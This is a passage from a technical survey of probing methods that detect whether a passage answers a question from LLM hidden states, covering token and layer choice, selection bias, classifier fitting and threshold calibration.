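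Attention pooling can need more data than a fixed pooling rule because the probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as what to detect in them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling at monitoring replies when the training classes were unbalanced. With balanced classes, it did nearly as well on short replies but remained substantially worse on longer ones. These results are for probes on transformed hidden states, but attention pooling roughly matched mean pooling on ordinary hidden states. Answerability probes could have the same difficulty, since they often train on about 1,000 examples with prompts of hundreds of tokens.

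### Why results on answer correctness don't carry over

Many of the closest comparisons come from probes that predict whether a reply is correct or supported by the passage. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reads both the last prompt token and the last answer token, because a probe at the end of the prompt can detect only signs that the model may be about to make something up, while a probe at the end of the answer can use the answer's hidden states.

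*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* concludes that the correctness signal is concentrated in the answer. Its detector combines hidden states with token probabilities and other internal signals from the context, the question and the answer. The researchers removed one part of the text at a time and retrained the detector. These are the AUROC scores when the model had a passage to work from:

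| Part removed | Main test set | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| Context | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| Question | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Answer | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.884 | 0.903 |

Removing the answer causes the largest drop in performance on the main test set and TriviaQA, but removing the question causes a slightly larger drop on PopQA and Natural Questions. The largest drop overall is 0.027. The answer tokens therefore add some signal on some datasets, but most of the signal is also available elsewhere.

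The same paper compares two versions of SAPLMA, an earlier probe that classifies hidden states. One version averages the hidden states across tokens, and the other reads only the last token. When the model was given a passage, averaging had the higher AUROC on the main test set (0.892 versus 0.883) and on Natural Questions (0.847 versus 0.805), but reading the last token did better on HotpotQA (0.760 versus 0.726).

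In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) check whether a response is supported by its passage by having a second model read the prompt and the finished response, then averaging its hidden states over the response tokens only. They leave out the context and question tokens because labels for correctness and support depend on the response. If several models respond to the same prompt, the second model's hidden state just before the response is identical each time, so a probe on that state could not tell a supported response from an invented one.

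The prompt already contains everything that determines the answerability label, so reply tokens can't supply missing evidence. Generating them does give the model more computation, which could help with questions that take several steps. But reply tokens also carry the wording of a particular reply, which may be why averaging over them did worse for Slobodkin and colleagues.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hidden states at the last generated token often contain noise from repetition or off-topic text, so it reads the last token of the first sentence instead. A probe on the prompt avoids this problem because it runs before the model has written anything.

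### How the wording of the prompt changes the vector

The hidden state at the last prompt token depends on what the prompt asks the model to do. Answerability studies have used three kinds of instruction.

Given a plain prompt to answer the question from the passage, the model uses the last hidden state to start an answer, even when the passage doesn't contain one.

The abstain prompt used by Lavi and colleagues instructs the model to check first whether the passage answers the question, and to reply "unanswerable" if it doesn't. The last hidden state then determines the probabilities of both "un" and the first token of an answer, so a probe on that state may partly detect the model's upcoming reply. The instruction also comes before the passage, so it can change the hidden states of every passage token.

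*You Only Pass Once* prompts the model to answer 1 if the passage contains enough information and 2 if it doesn't. The model then uses the last hidden state to choose between the two digits. The instruction comes after the passage and question, so it doesn't change their hidden states. The model replies with only a digit, so a system that must also answer the original question has to prompt the model again.

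The separate probes that Slobodkin and colleagues trained for the plain and abstain prompts had these F1 scores for the unanswerable class, in percent, with the plain prompt first:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 89.9 / 89.4 | 86.1 / 86.2 | 77.5 / 77.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | 90.4 / 89.9 | 87.3 / 87.9 | 78.3 / 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | 82.8 / 83.9 | 85.5 / 86.2 | 75.5 / 84.9 |

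In eight of the nine cases the difference is at most 1.1 points, so activations usually contain about as much linearly readable information with the plain prompt as with the abstain prompt. The exception is OPT-IML, which gains 9.4 points on MuSiQue. This could be a real effect of the prompt on a hard dataset or chance variation between two probes trained on 800 examples each.

Despite these scores, the hidden states could still differ between the two prompts. Each probe learned its own weights, so the signal could lie along a different direction under each prompt. Training a probe under one prompt and testing it under the other would show whether it does.

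Heindrich and colleagues tested smaller changes by rewording a plain prompt in five ways, for example by calling the passage an "excerpt" and the question an "inquiry". Their probe was not sensitive to these changes. All the versions put the passage first and none mentioned abstaining, so the result applies only to paraphrases of the same task.

Adding a few words before reading the hidden state can have a large effect on other tasks. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tried to read a model's answer from its unfinished reasoning after 1,024 tokens. The last hidden state gave an accuracy of 41.2%, the mean 45.2% and attention pooling 51.8%. Adding words that closed the reasoning and asked for the answer, then reading the hidden state there, raised accuracy to 78.8%. The added words contained no new evidence, but they made the model work out its answer at the position being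 read. Choosing an answer is a different task from judging answerability, so the gain for an answerability probe could be much smaller.

It is safest to use the same prompt in deployment as in training, and Rathmayr and colleagues require this for their probes. The table below compares the main choices of token or pooled vector for a decoder-only model when the passage comes before the question.

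| Vector | Cost beyond processing the prompt | Must the model generate? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Almost none | No | It may reflect the reply the model is about to give |
| Template position chosen by search | A search over positions during training | No | The search may favour control over the reply instead of detection |
| First reply token, after the model has written it | One generation step | Yes, one token | The probe may simply recognise the first word of the reply |
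| Mean over the prompt | Almost none | No | Passage tokens dilute the signal and add shortcuts |
| Maximum over the prompt | A score or comparison for every token | No | One unusual token can decide the result |
| Attention pooling over the prompt | Every token's hidden state during training | No | The probe may learn the wrong tokens from a small dataset |
| Mean over the reply | A full reply | Yes | The wording of the reply can obscure answerability |
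| Last prompt token after an explicit sufficiency question | A few extra prompt tokens, and a second prompt to get an answer | No | The probe may not work with an ordinary prompt |

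## Which layer and which component to read

Once the researcher has chosen a token, a 32-layer model has 32 hidden states that a probe could read. A probe could also read the intermediate results computed within each layer. Researchers usually compare the options with a layer sweep, in which they train one probe per layer on the same examples and compare the probes on separate validation examples. A sweep takes little compute because only the probes, which are small classifiers, need training.

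Huq and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one on the hidden state and one on the output of the feedforward step. They then tested the combination of layer and input that had the highest validation accuracy. Their validation set has about 717 items, so an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.011. A lead of one percentage point over a neighbouring layer is therefore weak evidence that a layer is better.

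### The last layer or a middle one

Slobodkin and colleagues probed only the last layer and the initial embeddings. F1 for the unanswerable class was at least 75.5 at the last layer and at most 48.4 at the embeddings. The signal must therefore arise between the two, but the comparison doesn't show where, or whether an earlier layer would have done better than the last.

There is some reason to expect that it would. The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer, so the hidden state there has to distinguish "Early" from "Norman-Arab" even if both replies rest on the same judgement about the passage. Lavi and colleagues cite earlier research in which lower layers mostly captured wording, middle layers captured abstract meaning, and upper layers specialised in the task at hand. Their method selected layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct for all four datasets, and layer 26 or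 27 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. However, they chose these layers with the same search that picked their token positions, and that search measures the effect on the reply, not how well a layer works for detection.

Huq and colleagues measured detection directly, layer by layer, in 16 models. In most of them, accuracy rose through the lower layers, peaked in the middle or upper middle, and then fell. The relative position of the peak was similar in small and large models. It also hardly moved between the base version of OLMo-2-1B and three later versions with further training, although that training raised accuracy. They attribute the stable position to the architecture, but the four versions also share their original training, which could explain it equally well.

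Three models departed from this pattern:

- Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M peaked earlier than any other model. It is the smallest of the 16 and a hybrid, which combines attention with Mamba layers that carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Hybrid design alone probably doesn't cause an early peak. Granite 4.1 8B, a hybrid that Kamiński and colleagues tested, did best on average at layer 26, more than halfway up its stack.
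- OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the largest model, also peaked early. Huq and colleagues suggest that its later training may be responsible, but in the OLMo-2 models such training left the peak where it was.
- Falcon3-7B-1.58bit is heavily quantised, meaning that it stores its weights at very low precision. Its attention features peaked extremely early, while its hidden states and feedforward outputs peaked in the middle as usual.

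The best layer may also depend on why the passage fails to answer the question. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) plotted hidden states at the last prompt token for questions paired with three kinds of document: relevant, random, and distracting (on topic but without the answer). In Llama 4, all three overlapped at layer 12. Random documents had separated from the others by layer 23, but relevant and distracting ones stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated fully. A probe trained with off-topic passages might therefore do well at an earlier layer than one trained on SQuAD 2.0, where the paragraph is always on topic. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so a probe might separate the classes at an earlier layer than the plots suggest.

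Yeh and Li also found that in the later layers, hidden states for relevant documents moved close to those for prompts with no document. They interpret this as the model's own knowledge gaining influence relative to the retrieved text. If they are right, this could help explain why probes get worse towards the top layers.

The largest difference between the classes can also be in much lower layers. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) compares 20 matched pairs of math problems, using hidden states averaged over tokens and a distance measure that needs no labels. In three models, the gap between the class averages peaked at roughly 1.0 in layers 2 to 5 and fell below 0.5 by the last layer. A later layer with a smaller gap can still separate the classes just as accurately if the spread within each class also shrinks.

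### Hidden states, feedforward outputs and attention

Huq and colleagues compared the full hidden state with two narrower inputs. One was the MLP output, the term a layer's feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron) adds to the hidden state. The other was a set of seven numbers describing how the last prompt token distributes its attention over the five documents.

Those numbers are the attention on the top document and on the second, the gap between them, the entropy, the agreement with the search system's scores, the coverage, and a margin. Entropy measures how evenly the attention is spread. If $a_d$ is the share that document $d$ receives, then

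$$H = -\sum_{d=1}^{5} a_d \ln a_d$$

If one document receives 60% of the attention and the other four receive 10% each, the entropy is 1.23. If all five receive 20%, it is 1.61, the maximum. Concentrated attention could indicate that one document contains the answer, but a document on the right topic without the answer might attract just as much attention, and the seven numbers include no information about the document's content.

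The hidden state gave the best probe in almost all the models, followed by the feedforward output and then the attention features. This order is plausible because the hidden state accumulates everything the model has computed for that token, while the feedforward output holds only what one layer adds. The attention features were also at a disadvantage because they consisted of only seven numbers, while the other two had thousands. They also describe the attention weights rather than the vector that attention adds to the hidden state, which could carry a strong signal even though the weights do not.

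The hidden state does not have to win, even though it includes the feedforward output. Write it as $h = m + r$, where $m$ is the feedforward output and $r$ is everything else. A linear probe then computes

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot m + w \cdot r$$

If $r$ varies a lot along $w$ for reasons unrelated to answerability, this variation can obscure a signal that is clear in $m$ alone. Something like this may happen in the base version of OLMo-2-1B, where the feedforward output did slightly better than the hidden state. In the three versions with further training, the hidden state again did better.

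Huq and colleagues also tried combining layers and components in three models. These are the validation accuracies on their three labels:

| Input to the probe | Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Hidden states, top three layers | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Hidden states, all layers | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Feedforward outputs, all layers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
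| Hidden state and feedforward output, best layer | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Only OLMo-2-1B gains much, perhaps because its signal is spread over several layers. In the other two models, a single layer contains nearly all the information a linear probe can use.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The individual coordinates of a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the hidden state as a much longer list of features, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable. It trains without labels, by learning to rebuild hidden states from a list $f$ in which most entries are zero:

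$$f = \text{act}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx W_d f + b_d$$

The function "act" sets small values to zero. Heindrich and colleagues used published autoencoders for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 features, and looked for single features that track answerability.

The researchers recorded the features at the last token for 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples, half of them unanswerable. They used cross-validation to select the most predictive features and fitted a scale and an offset to each. At layer 31, the best single features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD 2.0, while linear probes on the hidden state reached about 0.9.

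The linear probe's lead is unsurprising. Heindrich and colleagues mostly read the features before the "act" step, where each feature is $w \cdot h + b$ and $w$ is one row of $W_e$. A single-feature probe is therefore a linear probe limited to 131,000 fixed directions. Given enough data, an ordinary linear probe can learn any of these directions or a better one.

Gemma 2 seems to have features related to answerability, at least as SQuAD 2.0 defines it. Luck cannot explain a score of 0.8, even with so many features to choose from, because if all of them were independent noise, the best would reach only about 0.55 on 2,000 balanced examples.

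Heindrich and colleagues combined up to five features, and these groups did slightly better in domain than single features. Larger groups were closer in direction to the linear probes, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that a linear probe learns a specialised mixture of more general features. Both methods generally did better at layer 31 than at layer 20, including on new datasets, where neither method was consistently ahead. They tested only these two layers, so the best layer could be another one.

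### How picking the best layer inflates a score

Suppose a researcher tests 32 probes, one per layer, on the same 500 questions and reports the highest accuracy. If every probe has a true accuracy of 0.85, each measurement has a standard error of 0.016. If the measurements were independent, the highest would be about 2.07 standard errors above the true value on average, so the researcher would report about 0.883. The extra 0.033 is due to chance and would disappear on new questions.

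Real layers are not independent. Neighbouring hidden states are similar, and every probe faces the same questions, so the probes tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{expected inflation} \approx 2.07 \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation falls to about 0.015.

Choosing the layer on test data can inflate scores by widely varying amounts. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models for recordings of brain activity, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when it was chosen on validation data.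 A claim that middle layers are best can therefore result from choosing the layer on test data.

Inflation may be smaller for language-model probes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares 12 layers per model and finds an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports negligible inflation for probes of answer correctness, but it describes a search over the number of dimensions given to the probe, so this result is weak evidence about choosing a layer. According to research cited in *RobustModelMaker* (2026), inflation grows with the number of options searched and is worst with a few hundred examples. Many answerability datasets are not much larger than that.

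### Choosing a layer without the test labels

The simplest remedy is a separate validation set, as Huq and colleagues used. When there are too few examples to set some aside permanently, nested cross-validation lets each example serve both purposes at different times:

1. Hold out one part of the data as a test set.
2. Cross-validate every layer on the remaining data and choose the best.
3. Retrain the probe for that layer on all the remaining data, and score it once on the held-out part.
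4. Repeat with other held-out parts and average the scores.

The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ between rounds. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used this method on 444 tasks to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests from the hidden state at the last prompt token. Over 50 rounds, the procedure chose layer 30 of 36 in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and one of five other layers in the remaining 13. The average AUROC was 0.881.

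The layers Di Cicco tested had almost the same cross-validated AUROC, from 0.873 to 0.878, which explains why the best layer kept changing. These differences are too small to show that the model encodes correctness at layer 30 in particular. Di Cicco also saved only layers 29 to 36, and layer 29 scored highest 13 times, so an earlier layer could score higher still.

Correcting for the number of layers tests only whether the best layer could have beaten chance because so many were tried. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance threshold by the number of attempts. Kamiński and colleagues applied it to the weakest of their main results, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 conversations. With 49 layers, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.001, and their p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. The signal is clearly real, but the correction doesn't remove any inflation in the 0.686 that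 comes from picking the best layer.

When a probe is tested on new datasets, the choice of layer must not depend on their labels either. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer by cross-validation on the training set alone, keeping paired examples in the same fold. Kamiński and colleagues did the same in one analysis. In another, they picked the layer that worked best on the held-out datasets and presented those scores as optimistic upper bounds.

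Their main comparison uses one common layer per model, the one with the highest average AUROC when each probe trains and tests on the same dataset. They began with four datasets: two of math problems, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. Adding MuSiQue and a second set of questions with no known answer moved the common layer in three of the six models:

| Model | Common layer, four datasets | Common layer, six datasets |
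|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 29 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 26 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32 | 31 |

The within-dataset AUROCs averaged 0.94 to 0.98, so several layers were probably nearly tied, and a small change in the average could change which layer was selected. Switching layers makes little difference on the dataset a probe was trained on, but it can matter a great deal on other datasets. At the layer selected using four datasets, AUROCs for transfer between math and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. At the layer selected using six, the lowest was 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

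## Fitting the classifier and setting its threshold

Once the token and layer are fixed, each example is a single vector $h$ with a label. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ of a linear probe by minimising a loss, while the difference of class means gives them directly. The resulting probes can classify the same question differently even when both are fitted to the same examples.

### Logistic regression and its penalty

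Kamiński and colleagues first put every coordinate of the hidden state on the same scale, by subtracting the coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

They compute $m_j$ and $s_j$ from the training examples only and apply the same values to the test examples, so the test set does not influence the probe. Rescaling matters because a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. *You Only Pass Once* trained a network to reconstruct the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the network learned only to output a constant because a few outlier coordinates dominated its error.

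The probe then minimises a penalised loss. With $y_i = 1$ for unanswerable examples and $-1$ for answerable ones, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when every example lies far on the correct side of the boundary. The second, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights. Without standardisation, the penalty would most restrict coordinates with small values, because they need large weights to affect the score.

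Slobodkin's team trained each probe on 800 examples, and hidden states often have 4,096 coordinates or more. With so few examples, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin flip. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, setting $w \cdot z_i + b = y_i$ for every example gives 800 equations in 4,097 unknowns. These have a solution for any labels unless some hidden states are exact combinations of others. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode answerability.

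It also leaves the unpenalised loss without a minimum. Multiplying that solution by a constant $c$ makes the loss per example $\log(1 + e^{-c})$, which is 0.313 for $c = 1$, 0.127 for $c = 2$ and 0.00005 for $c = 10$, so larger weights always give a lower loss. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that the unpenalised fit exists only if no plane separates the two classes. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that such a plane always exists when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Even with somewhat more examples than dimensions, the fit may not exist, especially if the signal is strong.

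A penalty gives the loss a single minimum, and its strength $\lambda$ affects which direction the probe learns. At the minimum,

$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(1 - p_i)\,z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. Examples that the probe already classifies with confidence have $p_i$ near 1 and contribute almost nothing, so a weakly penalised probe depends mostly on the difficult ones. Under a very strong penalty the weights are close to zero, every $p_i$ is close to one half, and all examples count equally. With balanced classes, the sum is then proportional to the difference between the class means. Strongly penalised logistic regression therefore learns the same direction as the difference of means on standardised hidden states.

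Kamiński's team tried regularisation strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{2}$ and chose among them by cross-validation within the training data. Choosing the strength on the test set would inflate the score for the same reason that choosing the best layer there does.

### Difference of class means

The difference-of-means direction $v$ runs from the answerable mean to the unanswerable mean, and the score of a hidden state $h$ is $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. Dividing by the length of $v$ rescales the scores but doesn't change their order. A simple threshold is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, which assigns each hidden state to the class whose mean is closer in Euclidean distance.

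This is the best possible rule if the hidden states vary equally in every direction and by the same amount in both classes. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because of factors unrelated to answerability, such as the topic of the passage.

### Correcting for spread

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how hidden states vary around the mean of their own class. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record which coordinates vary together. The corrected direction is

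$$w = \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which hidden states vary a lot within a class. This method is linear discriminant analysis. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, no other score has a higher AUROC if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

A two-dimensional example shows how the correction can reverse a decision. Suppose the answerable examples have mean (0, 0), the unanswerable ones have mean (2, 1), and a new question has hidden state (1.5, 0.2). The plain difference of means is $v = (2, 1)$, with length 2.24.

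- The new question scores $(2 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 0.2)/2.24 = 1.43$.
- The class means score 0 and 2.24, so the midpoint threshold is 1.12.
- Since 1.43 is above 1.12, the probe flags the question as unanswerable.

Now suppose that within each class the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are independent. Then $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$, and the corrected direction is $w = (2/4,\ 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)$.

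- The new question scores $0.5 \times 1.5 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.55$.
- The class means score 0 and 5, so the midpoint threshold is 2.5.
- Since 1.55 is below 2.5, the probe passes the question as answerable.

In ordinary distance, the new question is closer to the unanswerable mean (0.94) than to the answerable mean (1.51). Most of its distance from the answerable mean is along the first coordinate, where a deviation of 1.5 is only 0.75 standard deviations. On the second coordinate, it is 0.4 standard deviations from the answerable mean and 1.6 from the unanswerable mean. If the classes are normal with this covariance, the corrected rule classifies 87% of questions correctly and the plain rule 73%.

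The corrected rule still assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If the unanswerable examples are more varied, for example because they mix false premises with missing information, the best boundary is curved. Logistic regression makes a weaker assumption, that the log-odds of being unanswerable are a linear function of the hidden state, so the classes don't have to be normal. If they are normal with a shared covariance, it learns the corrected direction given unlimited data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that replacing one direction with the other barely changed its results, but predicts larger differences on tasks where the classes overlap more.

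### Estimating the covariance from few examples

For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from 800 examples has no inverse, because it shows zero variance in most directions. The formula would give those directions infinite weight. Researchers deal with this in several ways:

- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps only the 200 directions in which the hidden states vary most, and applies the correction there. This discards any signal outside those directions.
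- *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks the entries off the diagonal towards zero, which keeps each coordinate's variance but trusts the correlations less.
- *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* adds a small constant, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, to every diagonal entry.

Adding a larger constant $\lambda$ moves the corrected direction back towards the plain one. In the two-dimensional example, the direction becomes $(2/(4+\lambda),\ 1/(0.25+\lambda))$, and the new question's classification changes from answerable to unanswerable when $\lambda$ passes 1.36. So the classification of a borderline question can depend on the value of $\lambda$, which papers often mention only in an appendix.

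Papers also use the name "mean-difference probe" for different rules. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the inverse covariance matrix, whereas Lavi and colleagues and *You Only Pass Once* use the plain difference in means.

The plain direction can be preferable even when it classifies less accurately. In the example, the classes differ twice as much on the first coordinate as on the second, but the corrected direction points mostly along the second, 56 degrees away from the difference between the means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this problem for logistic regression, which tilts away from the direction of interest to reduce interference when a dataset also varies along an unrelated feature. On true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that the plain difference classified about as accurately as logistic regression and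 had more influence on the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore uses the corrected direction to measure accuracy and the plain one to trace what affects the output.

Logistic regression detected answerability better than the difference of means when Lavi's team trained and tested on the same dataset. Its macro-averaged F1 was 86.5 on Llama 3 and 87.8 on Gemma 3, compared with 83.7 and 82.4. The correction may not explain the whole gap, because the team also trained the classifier on 2,000 examples per dataset and computed the difference-of-means direction from 1,200. They used the other 800 to choose the direction's layer and threshold, and they did not choose the layer for accuracy.

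### Choosing a direction by its effect on the reply

Each combination of layer and token position gives its own difference of means, so a researcher needs a way to choose among them. Huq and colleagues chose by validation accuracy, whereas Lavi's team kept the direction that, when added to the hidden states, made the model most likely to begin its reply with "un". If $p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}$ is the probability of "un" on validation example $i$ after the addition, a candidate's score is the average log-odds over all $K$ examples:

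$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p_{\text{un}}^{(i)} - \log\left(1 - p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

If adding $v$ raises the probability of "un" from 0.10 to 0.60 on one example, the log-odds rise from −2.20 to 0.41. The formula uses only the log-odds after adding $v$, which ranks the candidates the same way as the increase would because they all start from the same unmodified prompts. The measure works only if the prompt includes an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer.

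The validation labels play no part in this choice. A candidate that makes the model abstain on every question, including the answerable ones, gets an excellent score. Selecting by $\psi$ therefore favours influence on abstaining, and selecting by accuracy favours separation of the classes. Suppose the direction at layer 12 has an AUROC of 0.92 but hardly changes the reply, while the one at layer 16 has an AUROC of 0.88 and changes it a great deal. Accuracy-based selection would choose layer 12, which may hold information that never reaches the reply, and steering-based selection would choose layer 16. (Whether the model normally uses a direction when it replies is a further question, because adding a vector can create a hidden state that would not otherwise occur.)

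Vector length also affects the choice, because Lavi's team added each candidate at its full length during the search. A candidate could therefore be chosen partly because its class means were far apart. Length doesn't affect AUROC, since multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order.

Steering-based selection needs far more compute than a layer sweep. With 32 layers, five positions and 800 validation examples, it takes 128,000 runs through at least part of the model, whereas a layer sweep takes one run per example.

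*You Only Pass Once* uses a similar response but a different rule for the layer. The researchers add each layer's direction at the last prompt token, measure the average log-odds of "2" (the reply for insufficient information), and choose the layer where this response rises most steeply:

$$L_0 = \arg\max_{\ell}\,[\psi(\ell) - \psi(\ell - 1)]$$

Suppose the response at layers 13 to 17 is −8.0, −7.5, −3.0, −1.0 and −0.5, and declines afterwards. The strongest response is at layer 17, but the steepest rise, from −7.5 to −3.0, is at layer 15. Choosing the layer with the steepest rise selects the point where the direction starts to have a large effect. This choice depends on the difference between two estimates, so noise at either layer can change it.

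For their complete system, which also includes an editing network that changes hidden states to improve answers, the same researchers chose the layer by AUROC on labelled examples. The best layer depended on the prompt. On SQuAD 2.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, layer 27 did best with the prompt about sufficient information, but its AUROC was only 0.72 on the ordinary answering prompt. When they repeated the choice with the answering prompt, they got layer 18, and the share of questions on which the system answered correctly or rightly abstained rose from 0.562 to 0.697.

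### When a nonlinear probe helps

A small neural network can learn boundaries that no linear probe can. Suppose that along one coordinate the answerable examples lie at 0, questions with false premises at 2, and questions with missing information at −2. The answerable and unanswerable means are both 0 if the two kinds of unanswerable question are equally common, so the difference of means vanishes. No single threshold on this coordinate separates the classes either. A network with two hidden units can do it:

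$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ h - 1) + \max(0,\ -h - 1)$$

The score is 1 for both kinds of unanswerable question and 0 for answerable ones. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore treat their results from linear classifiers as a lower bound on how well answerability can be detected.

Extra capacity is less useful when there are few training examples. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit the training set perfectly. A network can't improve on that fit, though it may learn a different boundary, which may or may not work better on new questions. The network in *You Only Pass Once* has 128 hidden units and about 459,000 parameters, while a linear probe on the same 3,584-dimensional hidden state has 3,585 parameters.

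On four datasets, this network improved on the difference of means by at most 0.023. The measure was again the share of questions that the system answered correctly or rightly declined:

| Dataset | Difference of means | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.834 | 0.845 |
| RepLiQA | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| MuSiQue, shorter version | 0.619 | 0.642 |
| MuSiQue, full version | 0.508 | 0.511 |

This measure can hide differences in detection. On the full version of MuSiQue, the model answered only 7% of the answerable questions correctly, so passing more of them to the model would hardly raise the score. The comparison also can't show that the network's gains came from nonlinearity. Unlike the difference of means, the network learned by minimizing a loss on the labels, as logistic regression does, and on three of the four datasets the two methods read different layers. A logistic regression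 on the same hidden states as the network would show how much the hidden units add.

In another test, networks with the extra capacity outperformed a fixed direction on the task they were trained on but did worse on a second dataset. Using hidden states that the editing network had changed, they reached an AUROC of 0.972 to 0.979 on the training task, compared with 0.944 for the direction after a repair step. On the second dataset, they scored 0.846 to 0.867, compared with 0.888 for the direction. A nonlinear probe is therefore most promising when there are thousands of varied training examples and the questions it will be used on resemble them.

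### Thresholds from labelled examples

The midpoint between the class means is a good threshold only if the classes are equally common, their scores have the same spread, and both kinds of error are equally costly. Lavi's team instead used the ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC. Its axes are the true positive rate (TPR), which is recall for the unanswerable class, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of answerable questions wrongly flagged. A perfect detector reaches the corner where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. They chose the threshold $\tau$ that comes closest to it on the validation set:

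$$\tau = \arg\min_t \sqrt{(1 - \text{TPR}(t))^2 + \text{FPR}(t)^2}$$

The ten questions used earlier to explain precision and recall show what this rule favours. The last column is calculated assuming the same rates, but with only a tenth of questions unanswerable.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Distance to corner | Accuracy, balanced classes | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
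| 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Three of the thresholds are equally accurate on balanced classes. The corner rule selects 0.60 because squaring penalises one large error rate more than two small ones. It ignores how common each class is, because both error rates are calculated within a class. If unanswerable questions are rare, a threshold of 0.75 gives much higher accuracy, although it still misses two fifths of them. For its complete system, *You Only Pass Once* uses the threshold with the highest accuracy on labelled examples, which takes class balance into account.

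### Turning scores into probabilities

Platt scaling converts a score $s$ into a probability with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{unanswerable} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(As + B)}}$$

It has only two parameters, $A$ and $B$, so a modest number of labelled examples is enough to fit them. As long as $A$ is positive, it preserves the ranking of the examples and therefore the AUROC. Some probes need this step because they don't produce probabilities, such as the linear support vector machine in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which is fitted to find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

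Logistic regression produces probabilities, but they are often too extreme when the activations have thousands of dimensions, because the probe overfits its training examples. Kamiński's team therefore fitted Platt scaling on examples held out from the training set and flagged questions with a probability above 0.5.

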